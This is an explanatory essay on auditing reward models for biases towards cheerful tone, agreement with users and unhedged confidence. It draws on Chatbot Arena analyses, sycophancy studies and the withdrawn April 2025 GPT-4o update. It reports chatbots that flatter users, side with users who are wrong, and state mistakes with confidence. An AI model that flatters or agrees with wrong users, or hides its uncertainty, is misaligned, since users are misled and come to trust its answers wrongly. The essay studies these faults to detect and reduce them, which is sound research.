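Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, related sentiment to reward directly, using single-token responses so that length couldn't interfere. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For words in AFINN-111, a list that rates words from −5 to +5 for emotional value, they compared the rating with the reward.

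Words rated more positive got higher rewards. In eight of the ten models, the reward also rose more steeply with the rating among positive words than among negative ones. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words got higher rewards than positive ones.

A good reward model should produce this reversal, but averaging can hide it. If reward correlates positively with tone on some prompts and negatively on others, the average correlation over all prompts can be near zero even when the model responds strongly to tone.

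One-word answers are a poor way to study tone, though, because "Love" is the content of the answer here. In a paragraph about tax returns, a cheerful tone would be separate from the content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) comes closer to measuring tone by counting exclamation marks in full responses, because reward models can prefer openings such as "Sure!".

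### Votes in Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two models and vote for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one strength for each model. In Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the formula has extra terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + ...)

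Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which turns any number into a probability. Each z is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each γ measures how much that feature affects the vote. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both responses, so a difference of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the γs and the models' strengths together gives each model a strength adjusted for its style.

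*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji counts and tone to the style terms. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject matter. The table shows the coefficients from two fits, one with every style term and one without length and formatting.

| Feature | All style terms | Tone and emoji only |
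|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Answer length | 0.2381 | not included |

Voters preferred positive responses to neutral or negative ones, but length had a much larger effect, with a coefficient about eight times that of very positive tone. Controlling for length and formatting shrinks the coefficients for positive and neutral tone by almost half, so part of the apparent preference for positive responses was a preference for long, formatted ones.

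After the adjustment for style and sentiment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. LMArena had already said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Maverick version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The raw win rates show a larger effect, but they don't adjust for length or for which model wrote the response. Very positive responses won 64 per cent of votes against neutral ones and 78 per cent against negative ones. Very negative responses also won 54 per cent of votes against neutral ones. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where a scathing response is the right one.

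They also acknowledge that tone may go along with quality, and their sample responses show this. In the sample of negative tone, a chatbot lectures the user about the wording of a riddle and then gets the riddle wrong, so a voter could reject the response for either reason. In the sample of very negative tone, a chatbot correctly tells the user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The tone label evidently reflects contradiction as well as mood, so some of the "sentiment" effect may be an effect of agreement.

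All of these coefficients describe human voters, not a reward model, and the distinction matters when developers train on such votes. LMArena can remove the effect of tone from its ranking because it estimates that effect as a separate term, but an ordinary reward model returns a single number that includes any preference voters have for cheerfulness. As Shapira and colleagues point out, if a reward based on unit tests favoured agreement, that would mean someone had specified the tests badly. But a reward model whose scores rise with positive sentiment may have learned its data accurately. Developers would then need to change the data or the instructions to raters, since a more accurate reward model would still favour positive sentiment.

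A small preference for cheerful answers could grow when a reward model is trained on it. On WebGPT, a slight skew towards longer answers became a strong correlation between length and reward.

### The cost of a warmer tone

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested something close to a bonus for pleasant tone that leaves the facts unchanged. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 assistant replies in the voice of a caring friend, with instructions to preserve every fact, and fine-tuned five models on the results. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

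The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The increase in errors depended on what the user had said. When the message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on the same questions without personal context. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), the original model confirmed that the Apollo moon landings were real, while the warm one replied that there were many differing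 opinions about them.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Two models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone didn't explain the result. The warm responses were shorter, but an increase of 6.99 points remained after controlling for length. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly didn't drop, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the problem.

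The experiment involved no reward model, so it doesn't show that optimising a reward for tone would also reduce accuracy. It also tested warmth, and GPT-4o's instructions included validating the user's feelings, which is close to agreeing with the user. Some of the extra errors may therefore come from learned agreement. Still, the models became less accurate after training on replies that were supposed to contain the same facts, so a reward for warm tone deserves attention even when the warm responses in the audit set are all correct.

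### When positive tone is what the user needs

Sometimes the tone is most of what the user asked for. A wedding toast, a birthday message, or a reply to a nervous beginner who has just solved a first problem is worse without some cheer, and a reward model should reward cheer in these cases. A condolence letter needs a great deal of warmth but very little positive sentiment, and someone who asks for a roast wants neither.

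On factual questions, a pleasant tone may still make an answer easier to read, so a small bonus for it is defensible. The bonus becomes a fault when it is large enough to make a cheerful wrong answer score higher than a plain correct one. Fein and colleagues applied the same standard to length.

It therefore makes sense to sort the prompts by the tone they call for before looking at any rewards, and to compute the average within-prompt correlation for each group. A strong positive correlation is expected on toasts, but it is worth investigating on questions about drug doses or requests for criticism of a draft. The next step is to rewrite some of those responses in a flatter tone and have both human readers and the reward model judge each original against its rewrite.

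## Agreement: from preference data to the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A response should agree with users when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. Because users are often right, a reward model that rewards only accuracy will tend to give higher scores to responses that agree with them. Agreement will then correlate positively with reward even though the reward model has no fault.

### Splitting agreement by whether the user is right

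Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, study agreement with simple sums and factual questions. If a user suggests an answer to 18 − 12, there are four possible outcomes:

| | User says 6 (right) | User says 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Response agrees | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Response disagrees | Mistaken disagreement | Correction, or a different mistake |

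Vennemeyer and colleagues keep only the questions that a model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion. Without this filter, a response of 5 could be an ordinary error rather than agreement with the user.

Two imaginary reward models show why the split matters. Let a be the amount that a correct answer adds to the reward, and b the amount that agreement adds whether or not the user is right. Suppose that every response which disagrees with a wrong user gives the correct answer. The mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of disagreeing ones is then

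user right: b + a

user wrong: b − a

If a share q of the users are right, the average gap over all prompts is b + (2q − 1)a. The table shows the result for q = 0.8.

| Reward model | Gap, user right | Gap, user wrong | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only accuracy (a = 1, b = 0) | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Rewards only agreement (a = 0, b = 0.6) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

The first reward model is ideal and the second takes no account of the truth, but the average gap is the same for both.

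With equal numbers of right and wrong users, the average gap is b, so a balanced set of prompts gives a quick estimate of the bonus for agreement. The gap for wrong users matters more because, by the covariance argument of Shapira and colleagues, its sign determines whether training will at first increase sycophancy. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, agreement earns a sizeable bonus, but correcting a wrong user still earns 0.5 more than agreeing, so it is best to report the two gaps separately. A negative gap for right users would also be a fault, since it would teach the policy to contradict them.

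The split doesn't work for poems or matters of taste, where there is no correct answer. For these, a test can keep the text fixed and change what the user says about it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots to comment on the same piece of writing after the user had claimed to like or dislike it. Claude 2 found a flawed premise in an argument about the colour of sunlight when the user said they disliked the argument, but called the same argument strong when the user said they liked it.

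### The weight on agreement in human choices

All five chatbots were sycophantic, and Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether the human choices used in training were partly responsible. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which people had picked the better of the two. GPT-4 then compared the responses in each pair on about two dozen features, including truthfulness, friendliness, and agreement with the user's preferences, biases and beliefs.

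For each feature, a comparison scored +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if there was no difference. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these scores, with one weight for each feature, much as LMArena's formula does for style. The regression was Bayesian, meaning that it started with a prior distribution over the weights and updated it with the data. Under the prior, positive and negative weights were equally likely, and values close to zero were more likely than large ones.

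The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72 per cent, so these rather crude labels carry a good deal of information about what people chose.

Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of a response being chosen, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50 to 56 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 56 per cent corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.24. The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data was about as weak, yet the reward model trained on that data depended strongly on length.

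Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also removed features one by one. Matching the user's views stayed among the best predictors throughout, though an authoritative tone sometimes did better.

The regression gives some of the same information as the two-by-two table. Its weight on truthfulness corresponds to a, and its weight on matching the user corresponds to b. But it assumes that the two effects add, so it can't show whether people favour agreement more when the user is wrong. It also depends on GPT-4's judgement of what is true.

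The wording of the agreement question is a bigger problem, because it covers preferences as well as beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian, a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences better than a beef stew, and nobody would call that flattery. Some of the weight on agreement therefore probably reflects ordinary helpfulness. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) also find, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, that the wider literature hasn't examined whether people perceive the responses it studies as sycophantic.

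### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues next examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training data included the human choices they had just analysed. They applied best-of-N, with N up to 32, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness, and measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback: comments on an argument become more favourable when the user claims to like it.
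- Answers: accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
- Mimicry: the user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the response repeats the mistake.

Best-of-N reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased. Reinforcement learning with an older reward model increased feedback and answer sycophancy, while mimicry had no clear trend.

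Mimicry fell in one experiment and rose in another, although both used the same reward model. This is consistent with the covariance account, because the covariance depends on the policy and the prompts as well as the reward. Best-of-N started from Claude 1.3 and chose among responses to the test prompts. Reinforcement learning used other prompts, and what the policy learned from them could carry over to questions about poems. Sharma and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. The difference is another reason to check the correlation on the policy's own responses rather than on an audit set.

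Sharma and colleagues also built a less sycophantic reward model from the same network by adding an exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant promises to give them. Best-of-N with this version consistently gave less sycophantic responses than best-of-N with the ordinary one. The ordinary reward model therefore sometimes scored a sycophantic response highest when a less sycophantic one was available.

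Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't be its only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced it through 13 versions of open models, from the base model to the released one. Base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That training includes both imitation of example responses and optimisation against preferences, and comparing base models with later versions doesn't separate their effects.

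### Plausible errors and bare corrections

In their last experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared true and false responses directly. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The misconceptions ranged from the idea that vaccines are dangerous, in the easiest group, to the claim that every non-constant polynomial has a real root, in the hardest.

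A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One response only corrected the user, another also explained the error, and the third agreed persuasively. To make the agreeing response convincing, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and used a different reward model to choose the best one.

The Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeing response above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time, but much of this preference seems to reflect detail or quality of writing rather than sycophancy. The bare correction was brief and gave no reasons, while the agreeing response was the most persuasive of 4,096 candidates. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, and even for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response won only 45 per cent of the time.

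Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the correction with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were judging someone else's belief. People who held the misconception themselves might have been less willing to choose the correction.

Sharma and colleagues then applied best-of-N to a policy instructed to be sycophantic. With 4,096 responses per prompt, the Claude 2 reward model still picked a sycophantic response for about 75 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. A selector that always picked a truthful response when there was one would have picked a sycophantic response for about 25 per cent. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the policy had produced at least one truthful response but the reward model had scored a sycophantic one higher.

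These results date from 2023. Sharma and colleagues describe the set of misconceptions as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a few of the statements may be true.

### Five reward models in 2026

Fein and colleagues ran a more controlled test on the five reward models from their length experiment. They took multiple-choice questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, added a suggested answer to the user's message, and recorded which option received the highest reward. Because the options all answered the same question, they should have differed little in length or tone.

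For each reward model, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the correct option had the highest reward when the user made no suggestion. A reward model unaffected by suggestions would therefore agree with wrong users 0 per cent of the time and with right users 100 per cent. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the overall rate of agreement if 80 per cent of users were right.

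| Reward model | Agrees with wrong user | Agrees with right user | Overall, 80% of users right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 75.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 81.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 91.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 77.6% |
| Ideal | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The overall agreement rate is a poor guide to how often a model agrees with users who are wrong. DeBERTa has the lowest overall rate, well below the ideal, but it agrees with wrong users more often than any other model does, and about as often as it agrees with right ones. Skywork-Qwen-8B has an overall rate close to the ideal but still agrees with almost a quarter of wrong users.

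The AllenAI model would look nearly perfect in a test where users were always right. But a wrong suggestion from the user makes it switch from a correct ranking to an incorrect one on more than half of the questions.

The rates also depend heavily on the questions. The AllenAI model sided with users who were wrong on 75.6 per cent of school mathematics problems, but on only 26.5 per cent of PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. Four of the five reward models did worst on the mathematics problems, so an audit set with few of those problems would make the models look better.

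### Removing the signal for agreement

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the fault without retraining. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged the points for responses that agreed with the user, subtracted the average for responses that disagreed, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents agreement. They then removed that direction from every point h:

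new h = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the point lies along the direction, so after the subtraction the point's position along that direction can no longer affect the reward. The same method worked fairly well for length.

The method didn't work for agreement. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But it also reduced how often a correct suggestion from the user fixed a ranking that the model had got wrong without help, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, agreement with wrong users rose from 75.6 to 88.7 per cent, and the rate at which correct suggestions fixed wrong rankings fell from 96.3 to 27.6 per cent.

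Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 combinations. Agreement with wrong users fell in 17 of them, but the rate of useful help fell in 18. Both rates improved in none of the 20.

They conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as information the reward model needs. This is plausible, since a user's opinion is evidence about the answer when users are often right.

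Results from chat models suggest that a more selective correction might be possible. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed one direction for genuine agreement and another for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B. The two directions were almost identical in the early layers (cosine similarity of about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). Pushing the model along the sycophantic direction increased sycophantic agreement but had little effect on genuine agreement.

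Reward models may be different, but the method could also explain the contrast. Fein and colleagues used a single direction for all agreement, so removing it would likely affect both kinds. They also took it from the final layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two directions moved closer together again in the late layers. Computing a direction only from examples where the user is wrong, in a middle layer of a reward model, would test this explanation.

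### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

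In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

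Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive user reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

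The A/B tests were hardly an independent check, because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal came from. If people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, a more sycophantic model will get better ratings in the tests as well as higher rewards in training.

### What a correlation check might have found

Neither account includes reward scores, so we can only infer what a check would have found. The most useful check would have measured agreement on prompts where the user was wrong and correlated it with each reward signal and with the combined reward.

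If the combined reward is a weighted sum of a main signal m and a feedback signal f, with weights w and 1 − w, then for any prompt

Cov(agreement, reward) = w × Cov(agreement, m) + (1 − w) × Cov(agreement, f)

As an invented example, suppose that the covariance between reward and agreement, averaged over prompts where the user is wrong, is −0.3 for the main signal and +0.5 for the feedback signal. With 80 per cent of the weight on the main signal and the rest on the feedback signal, the total is −0.14, and training should at first reduce sycophancy. With 60 per cent on the main signal, the total is +0.02, and training should increase it. Changing only the weights reverses the effect, which matches OpenAI's description of a main signal that lost influence.

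The same arithmetic could explain why the individual changes looked harmless. If the covariance started at −0.14, three changes that each add 0.06 would leave it negative if made separately, but would raise it to +0.04 if made together. It would therefore have been important to repeat the check on the final combination.

Correlating agreement with the raw thumbs data would have been less informative. Each click usually concerns one response to one prompt, so the correlation would mix different users and subjects. People with sensible plans may be easier to satisfy and may also deserve agreement more often, so agreement could correlate with approval without causing it. It would be better to use the feedback signal to score several responses to the same prompt. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers, the users who click hold the beliefs in question, so their feedback might favour agreement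 more strongly.

Even a well-designed check would probably have caught only part of the problem, because much of the behaviour OpenAI described, such as fuelling anger or encouraging an impulsive decision, involves no factual claim. Tests that change the user's feelings or stated preferences but keep the facts the same would be better suited to this behaviour.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. For GPT-5, it also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. A check on a model trained this way should use a separate measure of agreement, since the model may have learned to score well on the measure used in training without becoming less sycophantic.

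## Hedging: reward models that mark down expressed uncertainty

The usual warning sign for hedging is a negative correlation with reward, because training will initially make the policy express less doubt, including doubt that users need. The policy will then state guesses in the same tone as well-established facts. A positive correlation can also be a problem, because the policy can earn reward by never committing to an answer.

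### Hedging, vagueness and refusal

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, discusses a user who gets dizzy when standing up too quickly. A response to this user could take several forms:

- Plain: "You have orthostatic hypotension."
- Hedged: "This is probably orthostatic hypotension, a brief drop in blood pressure, but I can't rule out other causes."
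- Vague: "Dizziness is complicated and a lot of things can affect it."
- Refusal: "I can't discuss medical symptoms."

The hedged response makes a specific claim and includes how far to trust it, while the vague one contains almost nothing that could be wrong. OpenAI marks the plain response as a violation. The response OpenAI approves gives orthostatic hypotension as the typical cause, lists its triggers, and explains when to see a doctor.

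A cautious reply also has to be helpful, though. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, OpenAI rejects a reply that only disclaims expertise and says the answer depends on the user's goals. The approved reply also declines to give direct advice, but it adds that index funds suit most people better and offers to give the arguments for and against buying the stock.

It is hard to change hedging without changing the other two. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, and refusals rose from 3.5 to 24 per cent. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. Another declined and recommended a licensed distiller.

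If the check counted refusals as hedged responses, a reward model that penalises refusals would appear to penalise hedging. It is better to label refusals first and exclude them. Vague responses also need their own label, since some reward models favour them.

### The ordering a competent reward model should follow

For questions that a reward model is able to judge, the ordering from Fein and colleagues is

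r(correct, plain) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain)

A plain correct answer is the most useful because the user can act on it straight away. Hedging a correct answer may lead the user to check it unnecessarily, but hedging a wrong answer at least warns them that it might be wrong.

The ordering allows ties, so a reward model that judges only correctness also satisfies it. The ordering rules out a reward model that penalises hedging in wrong answers, or one that penalises hedging in correct answers so heavily that an unhedged wrong answer scores higher.

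### Why correct and wrong answers need separate correlations

Policies tend to hedge more when they are wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine chatbots from 2023 multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to express how certain they were or to explain their reasoning. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53 per cent of the time and answers that expressed doubt 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Even a reward model that rewards only accuracy would therefore tend to score hedged answers lower.

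In the invented example below, a policy gives ten equally likely responses to one question. Reward model A scores the responses according to the ordering, while reward model B scores them only on how sure they sound.

| Response | Number | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, hedged | 3 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, plain | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

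Under both reward models, plain responses receive an average reward of 2.5 and hedged ones 1.25. The covariance between hedging and reward is −0.3 for both, so training would initially reduce hedging at the same rate with either model.

Splitting the responses by correctness distinguishes A from B. Among correct answers, hedging lowers the reward by 1 under A and by 1.25 under B. Among wrong answers, it raises the reward by 1 under A but lowers it by 1.25 under B.

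Under the exact solution for training with a KL penalty at t = 1, hedged responses fall by similar amounts, from 40 per cent to 13 per cent with A and 16 per cent with B. But plain wrong answers fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent with A and rise to 14 per cent with B. Hedging declines with A mainly because the policy makes fewer mistakes, while with B the policy learns to state its mistakes with confidence.

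The check needs questions with known answers, so that the correlation between reward and hedging can be measured separately among the correct and the wrong responses to each prompt. The correlation among wrong responses is more informative, and it shouldn't be negative. Among correct responses, a slightly negative correlation is fine, but a clearly positive one suggests that the reward model favours evasion.

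Eight responses per prompt will often be too few for this, because one of the groups may contain at most one hedged response. Counterfactual pairs avoid the problem, since every answer has both a plain and a hedged version.

### Testing five reward models with a fixed phrase

Fein and colleagues tested the ordering on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using such pairs with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The first two columns of the table are averages over the four sets. The last column shows how much less often each reward model scored the correct answer above an unhedged wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

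| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |

All five reward models scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, the reverse of what the ordering requires. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the five then scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged correct one more than half the time. One of those three, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a standard leaderboard for reward models at the time. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it had little room to fall because the model was already poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

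The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model got the question right. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the unhedged version of the correct answer higher on 99.8 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly and 98.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

AllenAI-Llama-8B was an exception on PlausibleQA, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6 per cent of the time. It favoured the plain version of the correct answer on 84.6 per cent of the questions it ranked correctly, but on only 23.5 per cent of the others. A reward model can evidently learn to reward hedging where it is unreliable, though this one didn't do so on the other three datasets.

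The opening phrase adds seven words, so some of the penalty could be for length. I doubt much of it is, because DeBERTa tends to give longer responses higher scores and still scored the hedged ones lower. A bigger limitation is that the phrase sounds odd before the answer to a school arithmetic problem.

Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation worked much better for hedging than for agreement, where it failed. The average loss of accuracy shrank to less than 2 points for the four newer models, and DeBERTa became slightly more accurate when the correct answer was hedged. Average accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent.

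The effect extended beyond the one phrase. In 257 cases on that benchmark where the correction changed which response a reward model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

### Confidence scores and labels

An older test expressed confidence in numbers instead of words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of better and worse responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10. They then compared two versions of each response, one ending with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3.

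Both models in the main test consistently preferred the high score, whether it followed the better response or the worse one. When the worse response had the high score and the better response had the low one, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

Trained policies showed a matching pattern. On common-sense questions, two models gave confidence scores across much of the scale before preference training and mostly near the top afterward.

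In one of two remedies they tried, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further on responses with confidence scores, so that it rewarded high confidence on the better responses and low confidence on the worse ones. With Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

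The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the response without its confidence score, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1. If the running average is 1, a response with r = 3 gets 5 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. A response with r = 0 gets −1 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. Stating high confidence therefore increases the reward only when r is above the running average.

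This also improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. But the running average covers many prompts, and rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. On a prompt where every response scores high, the formula would reward confidence in wrong answers too.

Fein and colleagues later replaced the numbers with the labels low, medium and high, because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct option first and which label gave the correct answer its highest reward. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two, before and after they partly or fully removed the directions associated with the labels.

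| Reward model | Unmodified | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |

High values in this table are good because they mean the reward model tends to prefer a confident label on questions it can answer and a less confident one on questions it can't. A value near zero could mean that the model prefers "high" almost everywhere or that it chooses labels more or less at random, so it helps to look at how often each label wins.

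Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two reward models built on Llama. In those two, the preference for a label apparently contained information about correctness, and removing the preference discarded that information.

### Human raters and hedged answers

The penalty on hedging may begin with the raters who compare responses. Zhou and colleagues searched the preference datasets used to train the DeBERTa reward model and found expressions of doubt in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. But the difference is small and could arise without bias, since hedged answers are more often wrong and raters may have chosen the correct ones.

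They also scored short answers to questions about capital cities with the reward model itself. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers expressing certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", averaged 0.82, and answers expressing doubt averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and doubtful answers corresponds to a probability of more than 99 per cent that the plain answer is preferred. As with length on WebGPT, a slight skew in the data accompanied a strong preference in the reward model. But in the later test by Fein and colleagues, the same reward model preferred the plainly stated wrong answer only about two-thirds of the time, so the strength of the penalty depends heavily on the wording and the questions.

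Because plain statements scored highest, a single scale from doubt to certainty would fit these rewards badly. With equal numbers of each type, coding doubt as −1, plain statements as 0 and certainty as +1 gives a correlation of 0.45 with the three average rewards. Coding doubt as 1 and everything else as 0 gives −0.84. Doubt and certainty should therefore be separate features.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of people rate the quality of responses and another rate their assertiveness. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68. People may also find good responses more assertive, so the correlation doesn't establish that assertiveness raised the quality ratings.

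The crowd-workers' counts of factual errors give clearer evidence of bias. The workers missed more errors than the researchers did, particularly in assertive responses. They also reported more errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers think the cautious responses contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

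Human ratings may not be a reliable way to decide whether a penalty on hedging is deserved. If assertive wording makes people miss errors, their ratings will share the fault that the check is meant to detect. It is safer to use questions with known answers.

### What hedge-word lists miss

Zhou and colleagues built their list by reading model responses, writing search patterns, and checking random samples of 100 by hand. They needed six rounds to pass 90 per cent accuracy. The final list has 105 expressions of doubt and 76 of certainty. It covers only English, and they warn that it may need adapting for other text.

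Some phrases don't belong clearly in either group. "I'm fairly confident" expresses some certainty and some doubt, and Zhou and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether to rely on phrases like this. Leaving them out of the count, or giving them their own category, is better than forcing them into one of the two groups.

A list of hedge words also doesn't capture what the doubt applies to. "Napoleon died in 1821, perhaps in the late afternoon" hedges a detail that few users care about. "The dose is 50 mg, but check this with a pharmacist" hedges the main claim without any of the usual hedge words. Four uses of "perhaps" about minor points count four times as much as a single "I may be wrong about all of this."

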